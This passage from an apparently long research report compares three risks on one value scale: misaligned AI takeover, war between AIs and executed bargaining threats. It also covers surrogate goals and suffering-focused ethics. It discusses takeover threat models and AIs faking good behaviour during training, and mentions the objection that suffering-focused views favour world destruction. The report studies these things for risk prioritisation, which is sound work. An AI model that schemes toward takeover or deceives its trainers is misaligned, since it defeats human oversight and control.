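One way to do this is to remove the other side's reason to take part. If conflict becomes less destructive, an agent may raise its demands. Suppose both AIs in the 60% example expect a simulation to settle any clash. Each then expects to get 50% of the resource from a clash, which is more than the 40% it would get by yielding, so both always demand 60%. If the simulation then breaks down half the time and they fight a real war instead, they destroy 15% of the resource on average, compared with 13% if they had no agreement.

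A cautious counterpart will therefore take part only if doing so doesn't lead to higher demands. DiGiovanni considers two tests for this. An agent passes the weaker test if it makes the same demands as it would have if the counterpart had stayed out. It passes the stricter test if it makes the same demands as it would have if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out. An AI that demands 60% from everyone passes the weaker test, but it fails the stricter one if it would have settled on 50% had it known that no simulation was available. Researchers disagree about whether agents need to pass the stricter test.

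Surrogate goals raise a similar problem of timing. If an AI already has the surrogate goal of preventing aluminium cubes, threats to make them give it something to lose when it decides how hard to bargain. If it adopts that goal only after setting its demands, it had nothing at stake in those threats when it set them, and a threatener has reason to doubt that the threats will work. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if the AI adopts them before making other bargaining commitments.

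Developers could also unintentionally make these agreements impossible to carry out. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI from changing its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached would solve this at little risk, but someone has to think of it in time. DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

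### Would aligned AIs avoid conflict?

Alignment directly prevents a misaligned takeover. Whether it prevents war is less clear, because an AI can try to do what its overseers want and still bargain badly for them. The US and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one in 1962. Torges suggests that both would probably have preferred complete surrender to the war they risked.

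An aligned AI would start a war that its overseers would have rejected on reflection only if two things went wrong. First, the AI must lack some skill it needs to cooperate, such as the ability to make binding promises, or it must misunderstand what its overseers want from a negotiation. It might know that they hate war in general but underestimate how much they would concede to avoid this one. Second, asking the overseers must fail to prevent the mistake. They may be dead or out of reach, the crisis may move too fast for them, or months of the AI's advice may have distorted their judgement.

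Aligned AI assistants could do this research much faster than people can, which is a good reason to postpone many of the theoretical questions. But waiting doesn't help with commitments that someone makes before the assistants are ready.

Developers may also be able to reduce conflict even if alignment fails. Suppose they train two systems and keep whichever scores higher. Each system can succeed by lowering the other's score, so training may reward a desire to harm rivals, whatever else the systems come to want. Developers could remove that pressure without knowing what goals the systems will have. Forethought likewise thinks it plausible that spite, which can rule out any acceptable deal, is more likely in AIs trained only on zero-sum games.

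Such crude influences seem more likely than detailed bargaining instructions to persist if alignment fails. But they have to take effect before the system understands its training well enough to fake good behaviour. Forethought also considers training several models and deploying the one with the best character, but calls this a desperate measure with a large chance of failure.

The two arguments show only that either problem, alignment or conflict, can be solved without solving the other. They give no estimate of how often alignment would fail to prevent a war, or how often work on conflict would succeed without alignment.

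### What developers could settle in advance

Torges argues that today's AI developers are better placed to prevent bargaining failures than the more capable systems that will follow them, partly because the developers know less. Suppose two companies are choosing between two rules for settling disputes. A far-sighted AI might calculate that one rule would give its side 60% of some resource and the other 40%, and fight hard for the first. Companies that can't tell which rule favours them each expect 50% from either, so they care mainly about agreeing on one. Torges adds that people are unusually averse to losses and tend not to feel the difference between a large gain and an astronomical one, so they may be more willing than an AI to accept an adequate deal.

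Developers could make their systems compatible, for example by agreeing on how to train them to negotiate or by testing them against each other before release. Or they could build one joint system, so that the participating developers would have no rival AIs to bargain with each other. Torges prefers the joint system from an altruistic point of view, although its builders would have to agree on whose goals it serves. He suspects that many developers would choose compatible systems because merging organisations is costly, and he knows of no case in which rivals merged purely to solve a coordination problem.

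His argument depends on developers noticing the problem and having time to talk. In a close race, each may lock in its system's behaviour before learning what the others have done. If one company is far ahead, coordination is easier because the others can adapt to its choice, but that company may also be able to take control by itself.

### Where the losses overlap

A war matters less after a misaligned takeover. If the AIs in control would create a future worth 0, a safe Pareto improvement between them would save many galaxies for the AIs' own goals but add nothing to the future's value. If their future would be worth −0.1 because it contained widespread suffering, a war that destroyed 30% of it evenly would raise its value to −0.07.

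One exception is that the victors may have goals of some value, and a war between them would destroy part of that value. Forethought thinks there is less reason to care about the values of rival misaligned AIs than about those of humans or aliens, but it notes that some of these AIs might partly share our values or care a little about people. Another exception is while humans still have a reasonable chance of winning, because a deal with a misaligned AI could then preserve a large share of the baseline that a war could destroy.

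Alignment can increase the danger from executed threats, because rivals can threaten an AI that shares human values with outcomes that are terrible by those values. Successful alignment would therefore make takeovers less likely, but it would raise the probability of futures in which a threat can do the most harm. Surrogate goals are most valuable in those futures.

### A scenario tree

To avoid counting a loss twice, we can follow each possible history to its end and subtract its final value from the baseline once. In this invented example, the baseline is 0.1. There is a 20% chance of a takeover that leaves the future at 0, and in 30% of those cases the AIs that took over later fight each other. If there is no takeover, there is a 10% chance of a war alone, a 4% chance of executed threats alone and a 1% chance of both. A war destroys 30% of all resources. Executed threats use up 1% of what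 is left, with an r of 10.

| How the future goes | Probability | Final value | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, no later war | 14% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0140 |
| Takeover, then war between the AIs | 6% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0060 |
| No takeover, war only | 8% | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.0024 |
| No takeover, executed threats only | 3.2% | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.0032 |
| No takeover, war and executed threats | 0.8% | −0.0007 | 0.1007 | 0.0008 |
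| None of the three | 68% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The expected loss is about 0.0264. Multiplying the total probability of each failure by the loss it causes on its own would have given 0.0285, about 8% too high.

The error is much larger for war alone. War has a total probability of 14.8%, so the shortcut gives an expected loss of 0.0044, but preventing every war in the tree would save only 0.0024. The saving is smaller because a war that follows a takeover adds no further loss, and a war that comes with executed threats also destroys resources that would have gone to suffering.

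In the same tree, if alignment work halves the chance of a takeover to 10%, it saves about 0.0092. The saving is less than 0.01 because the rescued futures face their own risk of war and threats. This difference is small when r is 10, but it grows with r. Once r exceeds about 206, futures without a takeover have a larger expected loss than takeovers do, so preventing takeovers makes the total worse. This result assumes that a takeover leaves the future at exactly 0 and that nobody carries out harmful threats afterwards. If surrogate goals made nine-tenths of the executed threats harmless, the threshold for r would rise to about 2,060.

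## Which loss is largest if good and bad outcomes count equally?

On a symmetric view, which gives equal weight to goods and bads of equal size, a misaligned takeover usually causes the largest loss of the three. Executed threats cause a larger loss if the future would have had little value anyway, or if threateners use a large share of all resources to carry them out. War rarely causes the largest loss, because the survivors can usually still use most of the universe.

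This view gives suffering no extra moral weight, so the harm-to-benefit ratio, r, depends only on its physical part. *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* uses 1 as its default guess for that part.

### The three losses side by side

A takeover loses b − v, a war loses wb, and executed threats lose t(b + r). In the table below, the low column uses the value of each input that keeps the losses small, and the high column uses the value that makes them large. The resulting losses are all illustrative, even where an input has a source.

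| Quantity | Low | Middle | High | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, b | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Sourced: MacAskill |
| Value after takeover, v | 0.3b | 0 | −0.1 | Middle sourced: MacAskill. Others assumed |
| Share lost to war, w | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 | 0.5 | Low calculated from Sandberg's distances. Others assumed |
| Share used for executed threats, t | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Middle sourced, but only as an assumption: Forethought. Others assumed |
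| Harm-to-benefit ratio, r | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Middle sourced: *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* Others assumed |
| **Loss from takeover** | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.6 | Calculated |
| **Loss from war** | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0025 | 0.25 | Calculated |
| **Loss from executed threats** | 0.0005 | 0.0105 | 0.25 | Calculated |

Takeover causes the largest loss in every column. In the middle column, it destroys about five times as much value as executed threats and 20 times as much as war. MacAskill's three baselines deserve more trust than the 1% for t, because he considers them a reasonable range, whereas Forethought chose the 1% for a worked example.

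MacAskill's figures don't quite measure b either. They are averages over all futures in which humanity survives, so they already include some losses from wars and threats. The difference is small at the middle values. If a tenth of surviving futures contained executed threats with t at 1%, the average would be about 0.001 below b.

The war row includes only lost resources, so it excludes wars that lose all of b by killing everyone or putting a system with worthless goals in control.

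### How likely threats would have to be

Executed threats lose more value than a takeover that leaves the future at 0 only if they make the whole future worse than an empty universe, which happens when t exceeds b / (b + r). If b and r are both 1, executed threats would have to take up more than half of all resources.

Executed threats that do less damage than a takeover can still have the larger expected loss if they are likely enough. The expected losses are equal when threats are (b − v) / [t(b + r)] times as likely as a takeover. If b and r are 1, v is 0 and t is 1%, a takeover loses 1 and executed threats lose 0.02, so threats have to be 50 times as likely to match it. This is impossible if the chance of a takeover is above 2%, because the probability of executed threats would have to exceed 100%. For war, the multiple is 1/w whatever the baseline, so it is 20 if w is 0.05.

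The loss from threats is proportional to t, so we can also use the average of t over all possible futures, counting those without executed threats as 0. A 1% chance that t is 10% then matters as much as a 10% chance that t is 1%. MacAskill pairs each of his baselines with a chance of surviving the century, where survival means avoiding an almost total loss of value. We can therefore calculate how large the average t must be, with r at 1, for the expected loss from threats to match the expected loss from failing to survive.

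If the chance of survival is 65% and b is 0.5, the expected loss from not surviving is 0.175, and the average t has to be about 12%. If the chance is 95% and b is 0.05, the average t has to be only 0.24%. If the chance is 99% and b is 0.01, 0.01% is enough. Someone who is optimistic about survival but pessimistic about what follows should worry about threats on a scale more than a thousand times smaller than in the first case. These thresholds would be lower for takeover alone, because the risk of not surviving also includes disasters such as pandemics.

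### What a lower baseline does

In this table, v is 0, w is 0.05, t is 1% and r is 1.

| Baseline b | Takeover | War | Executed threats | How many times as likely as takeover threats must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0105 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0101 | Just under 1 |

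The losses from takeover and war shrink in proportion to the baseline, b, because both consist of good things that never happen. Executed threats also create suffering, which a lower baseline doesn't reduce. As b falls towards 0, the loss from threats falls only to tr, which is 0.01 here. The loss from war is larger than the loss from threats when b is above 0.25, but much smaller at the baselines MacAskill thinks likely.

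According to Forethought, William MacAskill wrote in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that a future in which humanity survives would be worth less than 1% of what it could be. If t is 1% and r is 1, that estimate would make executed threats a larger loss than takeover. He has since raised it to 5–10%, which makes takeover the larger loss.

One reason for more optimism is that groups with different values could trade. If most people want a pleasant society much like ours, and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they want. But trade requires several groups to bargain with each other, which also creates opportunities for threats. If trade doubled the baseline b from 0.05 to 0.1, and t also doubled from 1% to 2%, the comparison would hardly change. A takeover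 would be 4.5 times as bad as executed threats, instead of 4.8 times.

A second connection between the inputs reduces the loss from takeover. MacAskill imagines we live in either a well-run world, with a baseline of 0.19 and a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, or a badly run one, with a baseline of 0.01 and a 38% risk. If the two are equally likely, the average baseline is 0.1. But 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the average catastrophe destroys a value of only 0.019.

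The loss from executed threats would be about 0.012 in the well-run world and 0.010 in the badly run one, again with t at 1% and r at 1. If takeovers follow the pattern of MacAskill's catastrophes, a takeover is less than twice as bad as executed threats, rather than the nine times as bad implied by the average baseline. MacAskill adds that worlds with a high risk of catastrophe plausibly also have a greater risk of threats.

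### The scenario behind the 10% figure

MacAskill introduces his 80% chance of survival and 10% baseline as an illustration, though he says they are close to his views. *Convergence and Compromise* applies the same figures to one particular scenario, in which a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AIs would, under good conditions, arrive at the correct moral view and want to act on it.

That scenario makes a v of 0 less plausible. If AIs tend to discover what is valuable and pursue it, an AI that took over might do so too. If its future were half as good as the one humans would create, the loss from takeover would be 0.05 with a baseline of 0.1. A takeover may not provide the good conditions that the scenario requires, so v could still be close to 0, but a high b and a low v need separate arguments.

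Forethought also considers a scenario in which beings with different preferences almost never come to agree. In its example, a person with a billionth of all power expects the future to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if they had all the power. By that person's values, a takeover destroys almost nothing, because they expected the future to achieve so little anyway. With r at 1, executed threats are worse than a takeover once they use more than a hundred-millionth of all resources, or about 200 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach.

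However, threateners have little reason to create something that only this person finds terrible, because the person has so little to give them. So a very low b could come with a very low t, measured by the same person's values.

### Varying one input at a time

The next table starts from the middle values and changes a single input in each row.

| Change | Takeover | War | Executed threats | Largest loss |
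|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0105 | Takeover |
| b = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0101 | Threats, by 1% |
| b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.015 | Takeover |
| v = 0.3b | 0.035 | 0.0025 | 0.0105 | Takeover |
| v = −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0105 | Takeover |
| w = 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0105 | Takeover |
| w = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0105 | Takeover |
| t = 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | Takeover |
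| t = 10% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.105 | Threats |
| r = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0055 | Takeover |
| r = 2 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0205 | Takeover |

The ranking is most sensitive to t, partly because the table gives t a wider range than the other inputs. Moving t from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the loss from threats by 100, while moving r from 0.5 to 2 multiplies it by less than four. Starting from the middle values, a roughly fivefold change in any one input would make the loss from threats larger than the loss from takeover. This happens if t rises to about 4.8%, r rises to about 5, or b falls to about 0.01. But b has a published range, and the symmetric view removes the moral part of the uncertainty about r. Nothing comparable limits t, which could be 0 if AIs reliably avoid carrying out threats, or several per cent if they don't.

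The share lost to war, w, is even more uncertain, but war can't be the larger loss if v is 0, because takeover then loses the whole baseline. War is the larger loss only if v exceeds (1 − w)b. For example, if a war used up half of all resources, the AI's future would have to be worth more than half the baseline for war to be the larger loss.

Threats would be the largest loss only if v were high enough that the AI's future was worth at least about 79% of the baseline. Lowering v increases takeover's lead. The possibility of aliens might lower v a great deal, since an AI with worthless goals could occupy galaxies that a good alien civilisation would have used. MacAskill thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did.

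But humans would occupy some of those galaxies too. Suppose that aliens would otherwise have used half of our resources, just as well as humans would have, and that they lose half of that share to whoever comes from Earth. If b is 0.05, this loss subtracts 0.0125 from the value of both the human future and the AI's future. That makes the takeover worse than extinction, but the difference between the two futures is still 0.05.

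### What researchers have estimated

No published estimate seems to put the three losses on one scale. MacAskill compares the scale of two broader problems. The first is failing to survive, and the second is surviving with a future far below its potential. He calculates that the second is between 1.9 and 9,801 times as large as the first, and guesses that the true figure is on the order of 100. The second problem includes executed threats and many wars, but also peaceful but mediocre futures, and he doesn't say how much each contributes.

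Researchers who argue for technical work on AI conflict have assumed without argument that the expected losses are high enough to deserve attention. Their arguments are about whether such work could prevent conflicts that alignment wouldn't. They expect critics to disagree mainly about how likely and how large the conflicts would be, and nobody has estimated either.

Opinion polls come closest to a direct comparison. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked whether "multipolar" worlds, where several AIs or groups share power, will lose to competition more than 90% of the net value that would otherwise be preserved. In this report's terms, that is a loss of more than 0.9b, or 0.045 if the baseline b is 0.05, which is nearly as bad as a takeover. The three work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which tries to build compassion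 for all sentient beings into AI systems.

Their poll measured how probable people thought such a loss was, so it couldn't distinguish a loss of 91% from one of 600%. One respondent, Dawn Drescher, thought astronomical suffering would be far worse than losing 90% of the value, and felt even the strongest agreement was an understatement. Tidmarsh conceded that such risks "break the scale".

Other respondents disagreed about what would cause the loss. Paolo Bova cited models of AI races in which, in the worst cases, rivals lose most of the future's value by competing, even when they bear much of the risk themselves. Ozzie Gooen attributed little of the loss to competition and expected reasonable groups to let capable AIs negotiate for them. He thought people were likely to lose 90% of the value by his standards, whether one group held power or many did, because they would choose AI arrangements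 he considers poor.

In the follow-up *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) asked whether extra work on AI-related risks of astronomical suffering is more important than extra work on existential risks. Fourteen researchers answered privately, and anyone else could vote on the Effective Altruism Forum. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* gives the results on a scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). The researchers averaged +1.2 and the public voters −1.2. The researchers were also more divided on this question than on any other, with a standard deviation of 3.2.

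Howie Lempel, a commenter, objected that about five of the 14 panellists seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and another on astronomical suffering. CaML accepted that the panel leaned towards suffering risks. The vote was also about where the next dollar would do the most good and, according to a footnote, not about which area matters more overall. Someone who thought executed threats were the worst possible outcome could still vote against the statement if they saw no good way to prevent them.

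## How do suffering-focused views change the ranking?

On most suffering-focused views, executed threats cause the largest loss of the three, even if they use only a small share of resources. Misaligned takeover usually ranks first on views that weigh suffering and happiness equally, but on suffering-focused views it can rank last or even count as an improvement, because an AI that creates nothing of value may also create little suffering. How much the ranking changes depends on how much more weight a view gives to suffering than to happiness.

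### Three ways to give suffering priority

The mildest suffering-focused view multiplies suffering by a finite moral weight, m. If m is 10, it takes ten units of happiness to offset one unit of suffering. A stricter view gives extreme suffering absolute priority. Happiness can outweigh a headache, but no amount of it can outweigh torture. The strictest view counts only suffering, so happiness matters only when it reduces suffering.

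Much of the debate goes back to a passage by the philosopher Karl Popper, which Toby Ord quotes in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* before attacking the views that grew out of it. Popper wrote that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. This supports giving suffering at least a finite extra weight, since one claim can be more urgent than another without cancelling it. The strictest version takes literally Popper's further claim that pleasure can't outweigh pain, least of all when they belong to different people, so we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for everyone.

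Magnus Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, argues for giving priority to extreme suffering in particular. He starts from the view that imposing a very unpleasant experience for the sake of a very pleasant one already seems bad. He thinks this trade gets worse as both experiences become more intense, so imposing extreme suffering for the sake of extreme pleasure is far worse. He adds that people rarely weigh the worst suffering properly, because even thinking about it briefly is so upsetting that they avoid the subject.

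### Can one terrible life outweigh any number of good ones?

In *The weight of suffering*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) derives a form of absolute priority, on which no number of good lives can outweigh enough lives of extreme torment. He starts from two premises that many people would accept separately. The first is that some number of tormented lives is worse than any number of "lousy" lives, which are only just not worth living. The second is that enough lousy lives can outweigh any number of good lives, however good.

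Suppose ten billion tormented lives are worse than any number of lousy lives, and that enough lousy lives can outweigh any number of wonderful ones. The first premise implies that even one tormented life is worse than any number of lousy lives. If one were no worse than a million lousy lives, ten billion tormented lives would be no worse than ten million billion lousy ones, which contradicts the premise. Now imagine adding a vast number of wonderful lives to the world. By the second premise, adding some number of lousy lives along with them would make the world worse overall. One tormented life is worse than all those lousy lives, so adding it along with the wonderful lives would also make the world worse.

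The argument assumes that we can compare any two populations, that the ranking is consistent, and that people unaffected by a choice don't bear on which option is better. Mogensen thinks giving up these assumptions either has drawbacks that are too serious or does too little to avoid the conclusion. For example, if some populations can't be compared, the argument still shows that there is some larger number of tormented lives, perhaps ten billion, that no amount of happiness outweighs. Ten billion would be one in a billion billion of the 10²⁸ future people in an estimate he cites.

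Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. One can avoid it by accepting that enough lousy lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony, or that some lives are so good that they justify any number of lousy ones. He argues that both options have drawbacks, as does accepting the conclusion.

Mogensen also doubts that our reaction to Ursula Le Guin's *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* supports absolute priority. In the story, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Mogensen suggests that readers side with the citizens who leave because the city wrongs the child by using her. When he imagines her in a far-off country, suffering for unrelated reasons, he no longer feels that the city ought to give up its happiness to save her. Executed threats are likewise horrifying partly because someone creates victims to use as leverage, and a person can condemn that wrong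 without giving the suffering itself unlimited weight.

### How a finite weight reverses the order

To apply a finite weight m, we multiply the physical part of the harm-to-benefit ratio r by m. If the physical part is 1, then r equals m, and executed threats cause a loss of t(b + m). Suppose the baseline b is 1 and the threats use up 1% of all resources, so t is 0.01. On a symmetric view, where m is 1, the loss is 0.02, a fiftieth of the loss from a takeover that leaves nothing of value. If m is 100, the loss is 1.01, slightly more than the loss from the takeover.

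With a lower baseline b, a much smaller weight m is enough for executed threats to lose more value than a takeover that leaves the future at 0. This table gives illustrative thresholds for m, calculated as b(1 − t) / t.

| Share of resources used for executed threats, t | b = 0.05 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 1% | 5 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 500 | 999 |
| One millionth | 50,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |

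At MacAskill's middle baseline of 0.05, someone who thinks suffering matters five times as much as happiness should rate executed threats as badly as a takeover if the threats use 1% of all resources. But even a large finite weight on suffering doesn't guarantee that threats rank first. If threats use only a millionth of all resources, they are still much less bad than a takeover at a weight of 1,000.

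The weight also changes how likely executed threats must be to have a larger expected loss than takeover. With b at 0.05, t at 1% and m at 100, executed threats lose about 20 times as much as a takeover, so their expected loss is larger if they are at least a twentieth as likely. 80,000 Hours guesses that risks of suffering on a cosmic scale are much less likely than human extinction, but says it's hard to know because fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing them. Forethought concludes that preventing executed threats is worth a great deal of effort, even if prevention has significant downsides, because so many moral views are sensitive to such threats.

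### The suffering already in the baseline

The calculation so far holds b fixed, but a higher m should lower b, because the human-run future would contain suffering too. If G is the good in a future and S is the suffering, both measured as they would be on a symmetric view, the value of that future is G − mS.

Suppose that G is 0.051 and S is 0.001 in the baseline, so the suffering is a thousandth of what the same civilisation could produce if it devoted everything to harm. This future is worth 0.05 on a symmetric view and 0.041 at m = 10. Once m exceeds 51, it is worse than an empty universe, even if nobody carries out a threat.

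The next table applies this invented baseline to two takeovers, a war and executed threats. In the first takeover, the AI creates few minds that can feel, and S falls to 0.0001. In the second, it runs a great many suffering workers, and S rises to 0.005. Neither AI creates anything good. The war destroys 5% of all resources evenly, and the table leaves out the suffering of those who fight it. The executed threats use up 1% of all resources.

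| Failure | Loss at m = 1 | Loss at m = 10 | Loss at m = 100 | Change in suffering, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, few feeling minds | 0.050 | 0.042 | −0.039 | −0.0009 |
| Takeover, many suffering workers | 0.055 | 0.091 | 0.451 | +0.004 |
| War | 0.0025 | 0.0021 | −0.0025 | −0.00005 |
| Executed threats | 0.0105 | 0.100 | 1.000 | +0.01 |

A negative loss means that the failure improves the future. At m = 100, the takeover with few feeling minds replaces a human future that is worse than nothing with an AI future that is nearly empty. The loss from the other takeover is about eight times as large as at m = 1. On a symmetric view, the two takeovers are almost equally bad because the loss comes mainly from the happiness that neither creates. On a strongly suffering-focused view, we can say very little about how bad a takeover would be without knowing what the AI will do.

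### Ranking the failures by suffering alone

As m rises, the goods in each future affect the ranking less, and the ranking approaches the order in the last column. If only suffering counts, that column alone determines the ranking. If extreme suffering has absolute priority, the ranking depends on the same column with milder suffering left out, and goods can at most break ties. Neither view fits on the value scale, so we have to compare amounts of suffering directly.

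On suffering-focused views, the ranking of a takeover depends on how much suffering the AI's activities would cause compared with human ones. An AI indifferent to suffering would create suffering minds for even a slight gain in efficiency. People who cared about suffering could choose less efficient workers that enjoy their work, or run simulations too coarse to contain feeling minds. But many people would want a universe full of life, which would create more opportunities for suffering. They might spread wildlife to other planets, or fill realistic games with characters that can feel pain. A nearly aligned AI might cause more suffering than either humans or an indifferent AI.

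Humanity's treatment of animals is a reason not to assume that human control would mean little suffering. DiGiovanni points out in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that people have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and about 70 billion in 2020. He thinks that aligning AI with human intentions is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks, which are risks of cosmically significant amounts of suffering. An aligned AI might serve people who don't mind causing suffering, and a misaligned one might have no use for minds that suffer.

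On these views, takeover could also be far worse than extinction, whereas on a symmetric view the two destroy the same amount of value if the AI's future is worth 0. Extinction without a successor leaves space empty, so nobody from Earth creates suffering there. After a takeover, a system that doesn't care about suffering usually settles space. Someone with a strongly suffering-focused view may therefore value AI alignment highly but see less benefit in preventing extinction from a pandemic.

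War is harder to rank because it could either increase or reduce total suffering. It hurts those who fight and those caught in it, and this harm could become very large if the victors use suffering minds as soldiers or workers. But war also destroys resources, some of which would have supported suffering later.

On Earth, the effect on who settles space probably matters more. Suppose a war has a 10% chance of ending civilisation for good and a 90% chance of delaying it. If the survivors' descendants have harsher values and would cause 20% more suffering, the expected suffering is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times what it would have been without the war. The war would reduce expected suffering only if the increase after a recovery were below about 11%. These figures are invented, but even very destructive wars would probably leave some survivors, so the values and institutions of whoever rebuilds should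 matter most.

### Would deliberate or incidental suffering be worse?

On suffering-focused views, executed threats usually rank first because the threatener chooses the suffering because it is bad. The owner of a factory or simulation that causes suffering as a side effect would often be just as satisfied if the suffering stopped. DiGiovanni argues for focusing on the worst plausible outcomes because some futures could be far worse than typical ones. The causes he lists include AIs that deliberately create suffering, and malevolent or vengeful people who gain control of powerful technology and may want to hurt others without demanding anything.

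But incidental suffering could be so widespread that it exceeds the suffering from executed threats, despite being less intense. Let a be the share of all resources used by processes that cause incidental suffering, and let k be how bad that use is as a fraction of the worst deliberate use. Incidental suffering is greater when a × k is greater than t. If a quarter of all resources go to workers and simulations that suffer a twentieth as badly, a × k is 1.25%, which is more than the 1% in the example of threats.

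Incidental suffering also needs no bargaining failure. For a threat to be executed, the threatener has to find a target who cares, the target has to refuse, and the threatener has to carry out the threat. Incidental suffering requires only that an activity is useful and that nobody in charge objects to what it does to the minds involved. DiGiovanni mentions the exploitation of minds for large computations, detailed simulations of evolution, and the spread of wildlife through the universe. Suppose there is a 1% chance of executed threats with t at 1%, and a 50% chance of incidental suffering with a × k at only 0.1%. The expected amount of incidental suffering is then 0.0005, five times the 0.0001 from threats.

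This case has some historical support. The Center for Reducing Suffering calls factory farming structurally similar to an incidental risk, though on a smaller scale, and DiGiovanni thinks it plausibly accounts for a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. Farmers wanted cheap meat, not animal suffering, and the animals had no way to make anyone worse off for harming them. But an advanced civilisation might find ways to get the same products without suffering, as people may one day do with meat, whereas better technology wouldn't remove the suffering from a threat that depends on it.

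The two stricter versions can disagree here. If only suffering counts, enough mildly frustrated programs can outweigh any number of torture victims, but no number of them can if extreme suffering has absolute priority. In the example with a quarter of all resources, incidental suffering is larger in total, but executed threats still rank first under absolute priority if none of the workers' suffering is extreme. Incidental suffering can also be extreme, as it is for many animals, so absolute priority doesn't always put threats first.

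### Is the extra weight coherent?

Ord argues that a finite weight on suffering doesn't make sense, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. If we measure both by how much they matter morally, a unit of suffering matters as much as a unit of happiness, so the weight m has to be 1. He thinks the only workable alternative is to measure both by how much they contribute to a person's own wellbeing.

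In a short video, Benthamite proposes a unit based on physics. One unit of happiness is that of the happiest brain that could be made from a certain number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is that of the most suffering brain that could be made from the same particles. We can then meaningfully ask how many of the happy brains would outweigh one suffering brain. The ratio r compares resources in much the same way, so the ranking of the three failures doesn't depend on a natural unit of feeling. But m becomes harder to interpret. Someone who answers "a hundred happy brains" might think suffering deserves extra moral weight, or might believe that the worst agony is a hundred times as bad for the person in it as the greatest bliss is good. The second person weighs everyone's wellbeing equally and still ranks executed threats near the top.

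Ord also objects that, if m does represent extra moral weight, a trade that makes everyone better off can count as making the world worse, which he finds absurd. People often accept some suffering for a greater benefit to themselves, as when they exercise or sit hungry through the end of a good film. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, both measured by their effect on the person's own wellbeing. If m is 10, the suffering counts for 50 and the happiness for 10, so the trade counts as making the world worse.

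One possible reply is to apply the weight only to suffering that people don't choose, or that they bear for someone else's benefit. Popper's remark about one person's pain and another's pleasure suggests a similar restriction, and DiGiovanni defines s-risks in terms of involuntary suffering. The restriction would leave the ranking mostly unchanged, because nobody consents to being the victim of an executed threat, but it would mean giving up the simple formula that weighs all suffering alike.

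Ord argues against the strictest version, on which only suffering counts, by imagining a joyful utopia without any suffering. If it were in danger of declining into a world where the only pleasures are muzak and potatoes, the strictest version implies that it wouldn't matter whether we prevented the decline. A takeover ranks so low for the same reason. If an AI replaced billions of flourishing galaxies with empty machinery, this would count as no loss as long as the machinery felt nothing. Adding happiness as a tie-breaker would make such losses matter, but Ord points out that we would still have to sacrifice the utopia to spare one inhabitant a pricked thumb.

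Giving priority only to extreme suffering avoids the pricked-thumb objection. Ord objects to this version by imagining a long series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the next, then agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh it. Anyone who disagrees has to accept a sharp jump somewhere. Either a barely noticeable increase in pain makes it infinitely worse, or adding one more pinprick does, or there is some small gain in value that no amount of extra happiness could provide.

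This objection and Mogensen's first premise support opposite conclusions. If great suffering is only finitely many times as bad as slight suffering, then enough slight suffering is worse than ten billion lives of agony, which many people can't believe. If great suffering is infinitely worse, then at some point on the scale between them, a small increase in suffering must cause a jump from finitely to infinitely bad. Ord grants that someone might accept this jump if they had to, and considers it less damaging than the objections to the strictest views.

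### Do these views welcome destruction?

The best-known objection to strongly suffering-focused views is that they would approve of destroying the world. The philosopher R. N. Smart made this point in 1958 in response to Popper. Killing everyone might cause great suffering, but far less than people and animals would experience if life went on. Ord adds that if a view holds that most lives contain more bad than good, it implies that murder benefits its victims and that the best health service would save as few lives as possible.

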